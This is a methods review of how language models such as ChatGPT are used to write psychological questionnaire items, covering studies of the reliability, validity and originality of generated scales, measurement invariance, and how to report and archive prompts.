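Barends and de Vries (2024), in *Developing and Improving Personality Inventories Using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, took the opposite approach, using a much more expert prompt designed to prevent repetition. They had ChatGPT write a questionnaire for the six traits of the HEXACO model, which adds honesty-humility to traits much like the Big Five. The prompt defined every trait and facet and gave seven rules for writing items, one of which forbade items that merely restate one another. De Vries had also written the short human-made inventory used for comparison,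 so the prompt had a great deal of expertise behind it.

The generated scales had four items per trait and an average alpha of 0.51, about the same as the human-made inventory's 0.53. Their scores correlated at 0.68 on average with the matching scales of a 60-item inventory, compared with 0.72 for the human-made one. The gap was clearly larger for honesty-humility, at 0.50 against 0.65. The short scales captured most of what the 60-item inventory measures, even though an alpha of 0.51 would usually be considered poor.

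Barends and de Vries also asked ChatGPT to rewrite the questionnaire twice, once for higher reliability and once for better content validity. They randomly assigned each of 682 people to one of the three versions. Neither rewrite was a significant improvement, even though ChatGPT had been given the definitions. The average alpha was 0.56 for the reliability rewrite and 0.50 for the content validity rewrite, and both had a slightly lower average correlation with the long inventory than the original did. The alpha for emotionality was 0.22 in the content validity rewrite, compared with 0.53 in the original.

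The researchers found mistakes that someone using the items unedited would have missed. ChatGPT wrote double-barrelled items despite a rule against them. It also labelled some items as reverse-worded when they were not, so anyone who trusted the labels would score those items backwards. When the researchers checked the items, they missed one of these labelling errors in the honesty-humility scale, and the item was included in all three versions.

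### Items that already exist

Two of the researchers in the undergraduate study compared each of the 25 generated items with the established scale for the same construct. None was a verbatim copy, and they judged only two to be close paraphrases.

A comparison with more scales showed more overlap. The first authoritarianism item matched an item in two other published scales almost word for word. Six of the ten self-esteem items closely resembled items in two other self-esteem scales and a well-being questionnaire. Two of those six had looked new in the first comparison because Rosenberg's scale contains nothing like them. How original a generated item looks therefore depends on how many scales someone checks it against. Checking every relevant scale by hand isn't realistic, because thousands of measures might be related to neuroticism alone (Hommel and Arslan, 2025).

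The comparison also showed that three of the ten established authoritarianism items had no counterpart among the fifteen generated ones. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that the two scales cover the broad construct equally well.

Paul ran generated items through Turnitin, a plagiarism detector, and it flagged three statements, all about emotional commitment to an employer. One was "I feel a strong sense of belonging to my organization". ChatGPT had written this same sentence in response to both the prompt that only named the facets and the prompt with definitions, in separate chats with its memory switched off. Both prompts also produced a second flagged statement, with one word's difference. Adding an expert definition did not stop the model from producing sentences it had apparently learned. Turnitin looks for matching text, so it could easily miss a paraphrase.

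Asking the model does not help establish whether its training data included personality inventories. When Barends and de Vries asked ChatGPT, the answer was no, but they could not check this, and Han and colleagues' results make it doubtful.

Overlap with existing scales makes the good results less impressive, because a scale put together from familiar items will correlate strongly with an established scale partly because it is the same scale in different words. Psychologists call two names for one thing a "jangle", and the undergraduate study describes this as perhaps the most fundamental problem with generated scales.

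### Tests with correct answers

An ability test is harder to write than a set of statements because the writer also has to know which answers are correct. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of five ability tests of emotional intelligence. Each item describes an emotional situation and asks what the person probably feels or what the best response would be.

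The final request for each test was a single prompt, but the model had just worked through the original items and received the correct answers to the ones it got wrong. The researchers also revised each prompt until the new items had the right form. The study therefore shows what a model can do with a whole published test as its example.

Five groups, totaling 467 people, each took one original test and its generated counterpart. In the table, the original's value comes first. Validity is each test's correlation with a different test of emotional intelligence.

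| Test | Share of correct answers | Alpha | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing emotions, work and private life | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.26 / 0.12 |
| Understanding emotions | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.45 / 0.38 |
| Recognising mixed emotions | 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.20 / 0.14 |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.18 / 0.18 |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.33 |

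The original and generated tests that Schlegel and colleagues report on were equally difficult only on average (0.62 and 0.63), because differences between individual tests cancelled out. One generated test was so easy that people got 93% of the points, which leaves little room to tell them apart, and another was much harder than its original. Replacing any one of the original tests, except the one on understanding emotions, would shift scores.

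The generated version never had higher validity than the original, and validity averaged 0.24 for the generated versions and 0.32 for the originals. Emotional intelligence scores usually correlate with vocabulary test scores, and these correlations averaged 0.14 for the generated versions and 0.24 for the originals. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Schlegel and colleagues also could not establish that the correlations were close enough to count as equivalent. The most natural reading is that the generated versions were modestly less valid.

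For the test on regulating one's own emotions, the generated version was more internally consistent than the original (alpha of 0.94 versus 0.76), but its validity was the same (0.18). People who sorted the scenarios by content made an average of 6.3 piles for the generated version and 7.4 for the original. The generated scenarios were more alike, which probably explains at least part of the higher alpha.

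Scores on the original and generated versions correlated at 0.46 on average. This understates how closely the versions agree, because unreliability limits the expected correlation between two tests to roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For managing other people's emotions, this maximum is √(0.49 × 0.43), or 0.46, and the actual correlation was 0.42. For mixed emotions, the maximum is 0.50 but the actual correlation was only 0.27, so the generated test may measure something partly different.

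Few of the new scenarios were copies. Another 434 people rated how similar the new scenarios were to the originals, and 12% of the 105 scenarios scored 5 or more out of 7 for similarity to at least one original. Most of those shared a setting, such as a missed promotion, but differed in the details or the emotion.

### Do experts write better prompts?

No published study seems to have asked experts and non-experts to write prompts for the same construct and then tested the resulting scales on people. The evidence for the claim about expertise is indirect. It comes from studies in which researchers wrote all the prompts and put more expert content in some than in others.

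*Personality by Prompt* (2026) comes closest to testing scales of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two Big Five questionnaires with two items per trait, one from a minimal prompt and one from a prompt that added definitions of the traits from the literature. The researchers gave both to 111 Italian students, along with an established ten-item questionnaire. For agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, scores on the minimal-prompt questionnaire correlated with the established scores at least as strongly as scores on the questionnaire written with definitions. The questionnaire written with definitions did better only for openness. The researchers conclude that adding definitions doesn't necessarily improve the result.

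With so few students, the differences may be due to chance, since a correlation of 0.50 in a group of 111 has a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.63. Each prompt also produced only one questionnaire.

The reliabilities from this study are also hard to interpret. The minimal prompt produced reliabilities from 0.62 to 0.90. The prompt with definitions produced 0.91 for agreeableness but did worse on extraversion and emotional stability. In a two-item scale, a reliability of 0.91 means that the items correlate at about 0.83. For a trait as broad as agreeableness, items that correlate this strongly are probably near-paraphrases. The established questionnaire had low reliability, as the researchers expected of such a short measure.

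Paul's dissertation is stronger evidence that a short prompt can be enough. The choice of prompt hardly changed people's scores or how those scores correlated with other measures. Job satisfaction correlated with burnout at −0.56 when the prompt had only named the facets, −0.54 when it had included definitions, and −0.58 on the established scale. Correlations with positive mood were between 0.50 and 0.52 for all of these scales. However, even the shortest prompt listed the facets.

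*Leveraging AI for Automatic Item Generation for Psychological Scales* compared three kinds of prompt on eight models, for one established and one new construct, and found that the prompt affected item quality more than anything else did. The researchers judged quality by expert review and text analysis, not by people's answers to the items.

The disagreement may come more from how quality is measured than from the prompts, since reviewers can notice differences in wording that barely affect respondents' scores. This inference rests on a few studies and may not hold for constructs that are less well covered in the models' training data.

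### Where a short prompt is most likely to fail

Short prompts have worked well for constructs that already have good scales, where researchers least need new ones. They are more likely to fail when the construct's name doesn't lead the model to much relevant text. Most of what follows is inference, because nearly all tests on people have used familiar constructs.

Paul leaves open how well language models write items for new constructs, and suggests that a model may fall back on related concepts. Some older evidence supports this concern. According to Paul, Hernandez and Nie's generated scales correlated with human-written ones at about 0.72 on average, but at as little as 0.39 for facets with no equivalent in the item bank they worked from. In *Leveraging AI for Automatic Item Generation for Psychological Scales*, some items for a new construct were too general or measured something unintended,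 while others captured aspects of it that the researcher had not thought of.

Two studies show that a model can write items for a new construct, but they don't show that a one-line prompt is enough. Hoffmann, Lasarov and Dwivedi, in *AI-empowered scale development*, used ChatGPT to help develop a scale for a new construct, the value that consumers see in shopping and similar activities supported by ChatGPT, and tested it on samples in four countries. *From human artefact to machine output* reports that generated scales on trust in AI, anxiety about it and its adoption were clear and consistent, with a clean factor structure, when people answered them. In both studies, researchers guided the model through a designed procedure, and the constructs borrow from large literatures on trust, anxiety and consumer value.

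Nothing in the output would show a beginner that the construct is poor. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, Monsa, Zohar and Arzy got GPT-4 to derive personality traits from an oven manual. They also had it write one questionnaire based on the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses and another based on astrology, and gave both to 600 people. GPT-4 predicted the answers more accurately for the astrology questionnaire (0.85) than for the psychiatric one (0.71). A questionnaire can therefore have fluent items and predictable answers without a sound theory behind it.

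A one-line request for items on trust in local government would probably produce items about a generic council. Where two councils serve the same address, residents could answer consistently while thinking of the one the researcher didn't mean.

A short prompt also leaves out who will answer the survey. The American testing organisation ACT (2024) compared items on social and emotional skills and found that human-written ones averaged 7.6 words and a fourth-grade reading level, while ChatGPT's averaged 12.6 words and a tenth-grade level. People with less schooling may struggle with ChatGPT's items, but a study of undergraduates won't show this because undergraduates can read them easily.

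Much of the text about stigmatised experiences such as drug dependence or psychosis was written by people who have not had them. A model given only the name of the experience may therefore write items from an outsider's point of view, which respondents may find insulting or irrelevant. A chat model might also soften the hostile statements that a prejudice scale needs. The undergraduate study gives little support for this concern, since the aggression subscale performed well and the conventionalism subscale was the weak one.

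There is some direct evidence on constructs with several facets. Besides the weak conventionalism subscale, Paul found that items on fairness at work, written from facet names alone, appeared to form three factors instead of four in one half of the sample, with the items on fair procedures scattered among the others. In the other half, the four planned facets fitted better than three.

The censorship pilot in *Is AI Smart Enough to Identify the Right Factors?* shows the same difficulty with facets that came from a model. The researchers started from a scale that Thurstone published in 1931 and prompted the model repeatedly, so it had more than a short request to work from. The model sorted its items into five themes. A five-factor solution fitted the answers of 227 students acceptably, but solutions with two or three factors fitted better.

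An expert might also have proposed too many facets, as has happened with many human-written scales. But an expert can give reasons for each facet and say what evidence would count against it. A researcher who uses a one-line prompt may not notice that the model's set of facets reflects a theoretical choice.

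## Deciding whether a generated measure can be used

Once people have answered the items, someone has to decide whether the scores are good enough for their intended use. Several groups have published procedures for developing scales with language models. They all want people to check the model's work, but they disagree about when and how thoroughly.

### What the published procedures ask for

*Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) To Generate a Survey*, a guide to AI-GENIE presented at an education research conference in Los Angeles in April 2026, has the shortest procedure. Its five steps are to define the domain, prompt a model for items, reduce the pool, validate the scale, and ask a panel of experts whether the items are relevant. Leaving the experts until last gives them fewer items to read. But if they remove an item, the validation statistics no longer describe the scale, and if they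 notice a missing facet, the researcher has to start again. AI-GENIE's checks also analyse only text, so a researcher who relied on them for validation could complete all five steps without collecting any survey responses.

In *Using Generative AI for Item Development*, Cheban-Gore, Belwalkar and Curnow (2025) of the American Institutes for Research describe using ChatGPT to write 45 items for each of three well-researched constructs. They read the items before testing them, and revised their prompt after reading the first ones. They recommend that a prompt state the construct's definition, the response scale, the purpose and the target population. Later checks were still needed, because even their extensive prompt produced redundant items and a pilot with about 700 people flagged some items for statistical problems.

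The ten guidelines in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Test Construction* (Suárez-Álvarez, He and colleagues, 2026) recommend comparing at least two models and having people review every item. The paper also calls the factor structure of people's answers the "gold standard", but neither of its worked examples includes any answers. In one, models wrote reading passages for a school assessment, and professional item developers judged them. The other is a scale of senior executives' moral values. A factor analysis of the items' embeddings suggested the expected six factors and fitted well, with a typical leftover correlation of 0.037, but no executive had yet answered the items. The guidelines also suggest using simulated data when collecting new answers would cost too much or take too long. Simulated data are reasonable for finding faulty items early, but they can't justify using the scores.

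Other guides cover related tasks. *Human-AI Synergy in Survey Development* describes BRASS Bot, a survey development tool that can also collect answers from language models automatically. *Large Language Models for Psychological Assessment* (2025) covers the use of models to assess people directly, as a supplement to questionnaires, so its advice applies only indirectly to models that write the questions.

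### A workflow designed for testing models

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, is the most explicit that the evidence needed depends on the claim. The workflow is mainly for researchers who give psychological tests to language models, for example to find out whether a chatbot has something like a personality. It requires the least evidence when a model is only a research tool, and much more when researchers describe the model's own traits, use it in place of human respondents or treat it as a model of human thought.

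For one-off materials, such as short stories for an experiment, Lin doesn't require the model to produce the same output twice. Researchers can revise the prompt as often as they like, as long as the final materials pass expert review and a test in the target population. This advice also applies well to questionnaires, since respondents see only the final items.

Lin's requirements for research tools are too light for questionnaires because they don't include evidence on internal structure. Tools such as short stories don't need that evidence, since they don't produce a score. Because a questionnaire produces one, it also needs the kinds of evidence that Lin requires of tests given to models, such as a sensible factor structure and the expected relations with other measures, but this evidence has to come from people's answers.

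Lin suggests that conscientiousness in a language model might mean following instructions closely and organising its answers well. This advice on redefining constructs doesn't apply to questionnaires for people, which can keep the ordinary definitions.

Lin recommends refining a prompt for text classification on one set of data and testing it on another. The same precaution makes sense for questionnaires. If a researcher tries five prompts on pilot respondents and keeps the one with the best results, some of its advantage will be due to luck.

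### Matching the evidence to the use

None of these procedures specifies what evidence a generated questionnaire needs for each use. The table below is inferred from the *Standards*, which define validity for a particular use of the scores, and from Lin's principle that stronger claims need more evidence.

| Evidence | Exploratory research | Comparing groups | Decisions about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
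| Content review | At least two people who know the construct | Also people who know each group | Also people who know what the decision involves |
| Factor structure | One sample may do if the result is labelled provisional | A fresh sample from every group | A fresh sample of people like those the decision will affect |
| Relations to other measures | An established scale and a neighbouring construct | The same, within each group | Also the outcome that the decision tries to predict |
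| Measurement invariance | Only if the study compares groups | Essential | Essential for any group that the decision could disadvantage |
| Reliability | High enough to detect the relationships of interest | Moderate reliability can be enough | High, with the margin of error for one person's score |

Exploratory research needs the least evidence because its conclusions are tentative and aren't used to make decisions about individuals. It still needs some comparison with other measures. Without one, a researcher who finds that a trust scale predicts voting can't tell whether its items measured trust or satisfaction with services.

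A fresh sample matters because choosing the best items favors those that did well by chance. Suppose 100 people answer 60 items that are unrelated to one another and to an outside measure. The ten items that look best will still correlate with that measure at about 0.15 on average. Their sum will correlate with it at more than 0.4, but in the next sample the correlation will be about zero. Real items are rarely this bad, but language models make it easy to generate large pools, and in a larger pool more items will look good by chance.

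Some developers of generated scales have taken this precaution. Hoffmann and colleagues used their first study to remove items and the later ones to confirm the structure of the shorter scale, which had fewer dimensions than they had planned. Atik and Erdemir (2025), in *Validity and reliability analysis of the Turkish life satisfaction scale*, tested a scale developed with ChatGPT on three independent samples of university students, including 503 people for the first factor analysis. The items formed one factor, and scores correlated at 0.74 with an established measure of life satisfaction. These results are good support for using the scale in research on Turkish students, but they provide little evidence on whether it could be used to compare students with pensioners.

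### Measurement invariance

A scale has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the attribute tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a difference in scores between groups may come from the items rather than the attribute.

A simple model of a rating makes this clearer:

expected rating = intercept + loading × trust

Trust is scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The intercept is the expected rating from someone with average trust, and the loading is how much that rating rises with each standard deviation of trust.

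Suppose that people in a town and in the surrounding villages trust the district council equally, and that each of four items has a loading of 0.6 in both places. These figures are invented.

| Item | Intercept, town | Intercept, villages |
|---|---|---|
| "The district council admits its mistakes." | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "The district council keeps its promises." | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| "The district council spends money carefully." | 2.7 | 2.7 |
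| "The district council would look after my street even if nobody complained." | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The last item causes the problem. In the villages, looking after a street mostly means mending the road, which is the county council's job, so villagers give lower ratings on it than townspeople who trust the district council just as much.

The average scores differ by 0.2 points even though trust is the same. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.8, scale scores have a standard deviation of 0.72, so the villages appear to be 0.28 standard deviations less trusting. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, and the difference will be significant in any ordinary test. A larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

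Researchers usually check invariance in stages. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in every group. Metric invariance adds equal loadings. If an item had a loading of 0.6 in the town and 0.2 in the villages, the same difference in trust would produce a difference in ratings three times as large in the town as in the villages. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which the town and villages in the example don't have. Lin notes that configural and metric invariance aren't enough for comparing averages. For ratings with only a few options, researchers test the thresholds between neighbouring answers instead of the intercepts.

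Nobody can observe trust directly, so the test compares two versions of the statistical model, one that lets the intercepts differ between groups and one that holds them equal. If the version with equal intercepts fits the answers clearly worse, the researcher looks for the items responsible. Here, the other three items would show no difference between town and villages, so the item about the street would stand out, and dropping it would remove the false difference.

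The method depends on most of the items working properly. If villagers rated every item 0.2 points lower because they were more reluctant to praise any institution, the whole shift would appear in the model as lower trust. A successful invariance test can't rule out this kind of bias.

Comparisons over time have the same problem if the wording changes between surveys. Stanton (2026), in *Mini-review*, cites two other teams who warn that researchers must test whether alternate forms written with AI are equivalent. The higher ratings for ChatGPT's body awareness items show why this testing is needed.

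### Decisions about individuals

Random errors largely cancel out in the average of 500 people, but nothing cancels them in one person's score. The standard error of a single score is:

standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

With a reliability of 0.80, which many researchers would consider good, the standard error is 0.45 standard deviations. A 95% margin is therefore almost 0.9 standard deviations in either direction.

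If an employer selects the top 20% of applicants on such a scale and scores are normally distributed, about 35% of those selected would miss the cut on an equally reliable second version. Raising the reliability to 0.90 lowers this to about 25%. Repetitive items would raise the reliability coefficient without improving the decision, so the employer also needs to know whether scores predict job performance, which a correlation with another personality questionnaire doesn't establish.

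For high-stakes tests, Cheban-Gore and colleagues also recommend generating items on a secure platform that only the organisation can access, and telling candidates that AI helped to write the test. They encountered no leaks or complaints themselves.

A secure platform solves only part of the problem, because candidates can prompt a model too. ChatGPT produced the same sentence word for word under two of Paul's prompts, so an applicant who asks a chatbot for typical items on commitment to an employer might see items very close to those on the real test. This may not matter much for a personality scale, since most people already know which answer an employer wants, but it could matter a great deal for an ability test with correct answers.

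Cheban-Gore and colleagues cite a New York City law on automated employment decision tools to support telling candidates that a model wrote the questionnaire. It isn't clear that such a law covers a questionnaire that a model wrote but people score in the ordinary way. Candidates may still want to know, and employers can easily tell them.

### Reporting the prompt

Choosing a prompt is a research decision, like choosing a sample, and readers need to know how the researcher made it. Writing only "We used ChatGPT to generate items" gives them too little information. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that "ChatGPT" can refer to several models, each with several dated versions. The same model can also behave differently on a website and through a programming interface, because the provider may add hidden instructions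 to one of them.

The GUIDE-LLM checklist was published in July 2026. Sixty-eight researchers rated 29 draft items, and 80 then voted on a revised list. The 14 items in the final checklist each won more than two-thirds of the votes. Many of the voters also helped write the paper, a limitation the team acknowledge.

On the *GUIDE-LLM* form, researchers are asked to report the exact prompts, the model's version, the date, the settings and the number of runs. They are also asked who reviewed the output, how the reviewers selected what to review, and what happened to unusable output. If researchers revised the prompt, they should say whether they had planned the changes or made them after seeing results. This matters for generated scales because a researcher who tries twenty prompts and reports only one has hidden most of the selection.

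Some questions that matter a lot for questionnaires are only optional because they fell short of the required votes. Two of them are why the prompt was designed as it was and whether the model might have seen the test materials in training. Anyone publishing a generated scale should still answer both.

A full report need not be long. For the trust scale, it might read as follows, with invented figures:

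> We generated the items on 2 December 2026 through the provider's API, using the exact model version named in the archive. Each run was a new session without memory. We requested a temperature of 1, the only value the model accepts. We ran three prompts five times each, which produced 180 items. A program removed 71 near-duplicates, and two reviewers rejected another 58. We reworded nine of the remaining 51 items. We fielded twelve items, including four of the reworded ones. The archive contains every prompt, including two we abandoned after reading their output, and the reason for each rejection.

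The last few sentences of such a report matter most for judging whether the model "wrote" the scale. If people reworded four of the twelve items, good results are partly evidence of how well those people edited.

In *Is it Okay to Use Generative AI in Sociological Research?*, Stuhler, Stoltz and colleagues (2026) asked sociologists about 19 uses of generative AI in research. Only 5% found all of them unacceptable. Most (82.2%) supported mandatory disclosure statements in journals, but only 22% said they trust such statements. Opinions on particular uses were often split. For example, 40% considered it unacceptable to have a model write the outline of an article, while 34% considered it acceptable even without disclosure.

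Some distrust is understandable, since readers usually can't check a short statement about AI use. A dated log of prompts and outputs lets them see whether a fielded item appears in the output and how much someone changed it. A dishonest researcher could still leave out failed runs, but would have to falsify a detailed record rather than write one vague sentence. Survey methodologists have reason to agree on practices like this soon. Rothschild, Buskirk and colleagues (2025) describe the present as a "critical early phase" for the use of AI in survey research.

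### Why the items need an archive

Because of the random draws, researchers may be unable to generate the same items again, even from a complete report. Lin explains that output can vary even at a temperature of 0, which should always select the most likely word, because of tiny differences in how computers round numbers. Providers also update models without announcing it. Lin cites Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between March and June 2023. Stanton notes that researchers can adjust some models to give repeatable output, but the next version will again make earlier output hard to reproduce.

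Running a model on one's own computer avoids updates made without notice, and an archived copy should remain available. This makes the items easier to reproduce but does not guarantee that they can be, because the random draws and rounding may still vary.

Exactly reproducing the process that generated a questionnaire matters less than it might seem, because other researchers can copy the items from a file. They shouldn't generate new items from the published prompt instead, because that would give them a new scale, and the evidence for the original wouldn't automatically apply to it.

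Researchers should therefore finalise the wording before collecting the main data. They should archive the items in the order people saw them, along with the instructions, answer options, scoring rules and any translations. Lin also recommends keeping the model's raw output and depositing the material in a public repository. For a hiring test, a public file would give applicants the questions, so the organisation would need an archive that only auditors and approved researchers can open.

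A small later edit can also change the results. If someone changes "my street" to "my area" in the trust scale, villagers may no longer think of potholes, and their ratings could rise. The edit might well improve the item, but the new ratings can't be compared with those from earlier surveys unless some respondents answer both versions.

### Running several defensible prompts

An expert could often write more than one reasonable prompt for the same construct. For trust in a council, one prompt might specify capability, honesty and concern for residents, while another might leave out capability because a clumsy council can still be trustworthy. Readers should know if a finding depends on which prompt the researcher happened to use.

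Statisticians do something similar in a "multiverse" analysis, where they repeat a data analysis under many defensible choices and report how much the answer changes. Brooks applied this idea to the software that screens generated items. A natural extension would be to vary the prompts and then collect people's answers, but this is an inference, since these sources describe no established procedure for it. Paul's comparison of three kinds of prompt comes close, and the prompt hardly affected how job satisfaction correlated with burnout.

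For example, a researcher could generate short trust scales from three prompts and give all of them to the same respondents in random order. If trust correlated with voting in local elections at 0.31, 0.28 and 0.12 (invented figures), the paper should report all three correlations, because an average of 0.24 would hide how much lower one of them is. The lowest correlation might come from the prompt that didn't mention capability, which would suggest that people vote because they think the council can get things done. It might also come from a few bad items, so the researcher would need to run each prompt several times to tell which.

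Extra prompts also give a researcher more chances to find the desired result. To prevent this, the researcher can name one prompt as the main one before collecting answers and treat the others as checks. Lin likewise recommends separating a few planned tests from a wider set of exploratory ones.

Agreement between prompts has limited value if one person wrote them all, because the prompts will probably share that person's assumptions. It's better to have another expert write at least one prompt, preferably without seeing the first.

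### Two uses of the trust scale

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether residents who trust their district council are more likely to attend its public meetings. The study covers one district and won't be used to make decisions about individual residents, so exploratory standards apply. The results below are invented.

Two specialists in local government review the twelve items, and 300 residents answer them. The researcher drops two items and gives the remaining ten to another 300 people. In both samples, the items form one factor instead of the three facets in the prompt. The total score is still usable, but the researcher shouldn't report separate scores for capability, honesty and concern.

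Scores on the generated measure correlate at 0.70 with an established measure of trust in local government, at 0.40 with satisfaction with services and at 0.30 with support for the ruling party. This is a reasonable pattern for a measure of trust. The scores also correlate at 0.20 with attendance at meetings, but party support could explain part of this, because party supporters attend more meetings (a correlation of 0.25). After accounting for party support, the correlation between trust and attendance falls to 0.14.

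The researcher can use the scale for this study. They can report a weak relationship between trust and attendance in one district, publish the prompt and the items, and say that the planned facets did not appear.

Suppose a national body wants to give the same ten items to residents of 30 districts and publish a ranking of councils. In parts of England, one council provides all local services, so items about "the district council" make no sense there. The national body would have to leave those places out of the ranking or reword the items and test the new wording.

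The body has to test whether the items work the same way across the remaining districts. The item about looking after a street may fail, as it did in the village example, but it is easy to remove. Party loyalty is harder to deal with, because if it shifts the ratings of every item, the scale could pass the invariance test even though the ranking partly reflected the popularity of national parties.

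The ranking would also need large samples. With 200 respondents per district and a standard deviation of 0.72, the difference between two district averages has a standard error of 0.07. If all 30 averages lie between 2.7 and 3.1, councils next to each other in the ranking will typically differ by about 0.01, so their order will be mostly due to chance.

The national body shouldn't publish the ranking on this evidence. It could report broad groups of councils instead, but only after running the invariance tests and comparing residents with similar party loyalties. If it wants to repeat the survey the following year, it should reuse the archived items unchanged, even if a newer model could write better ones.
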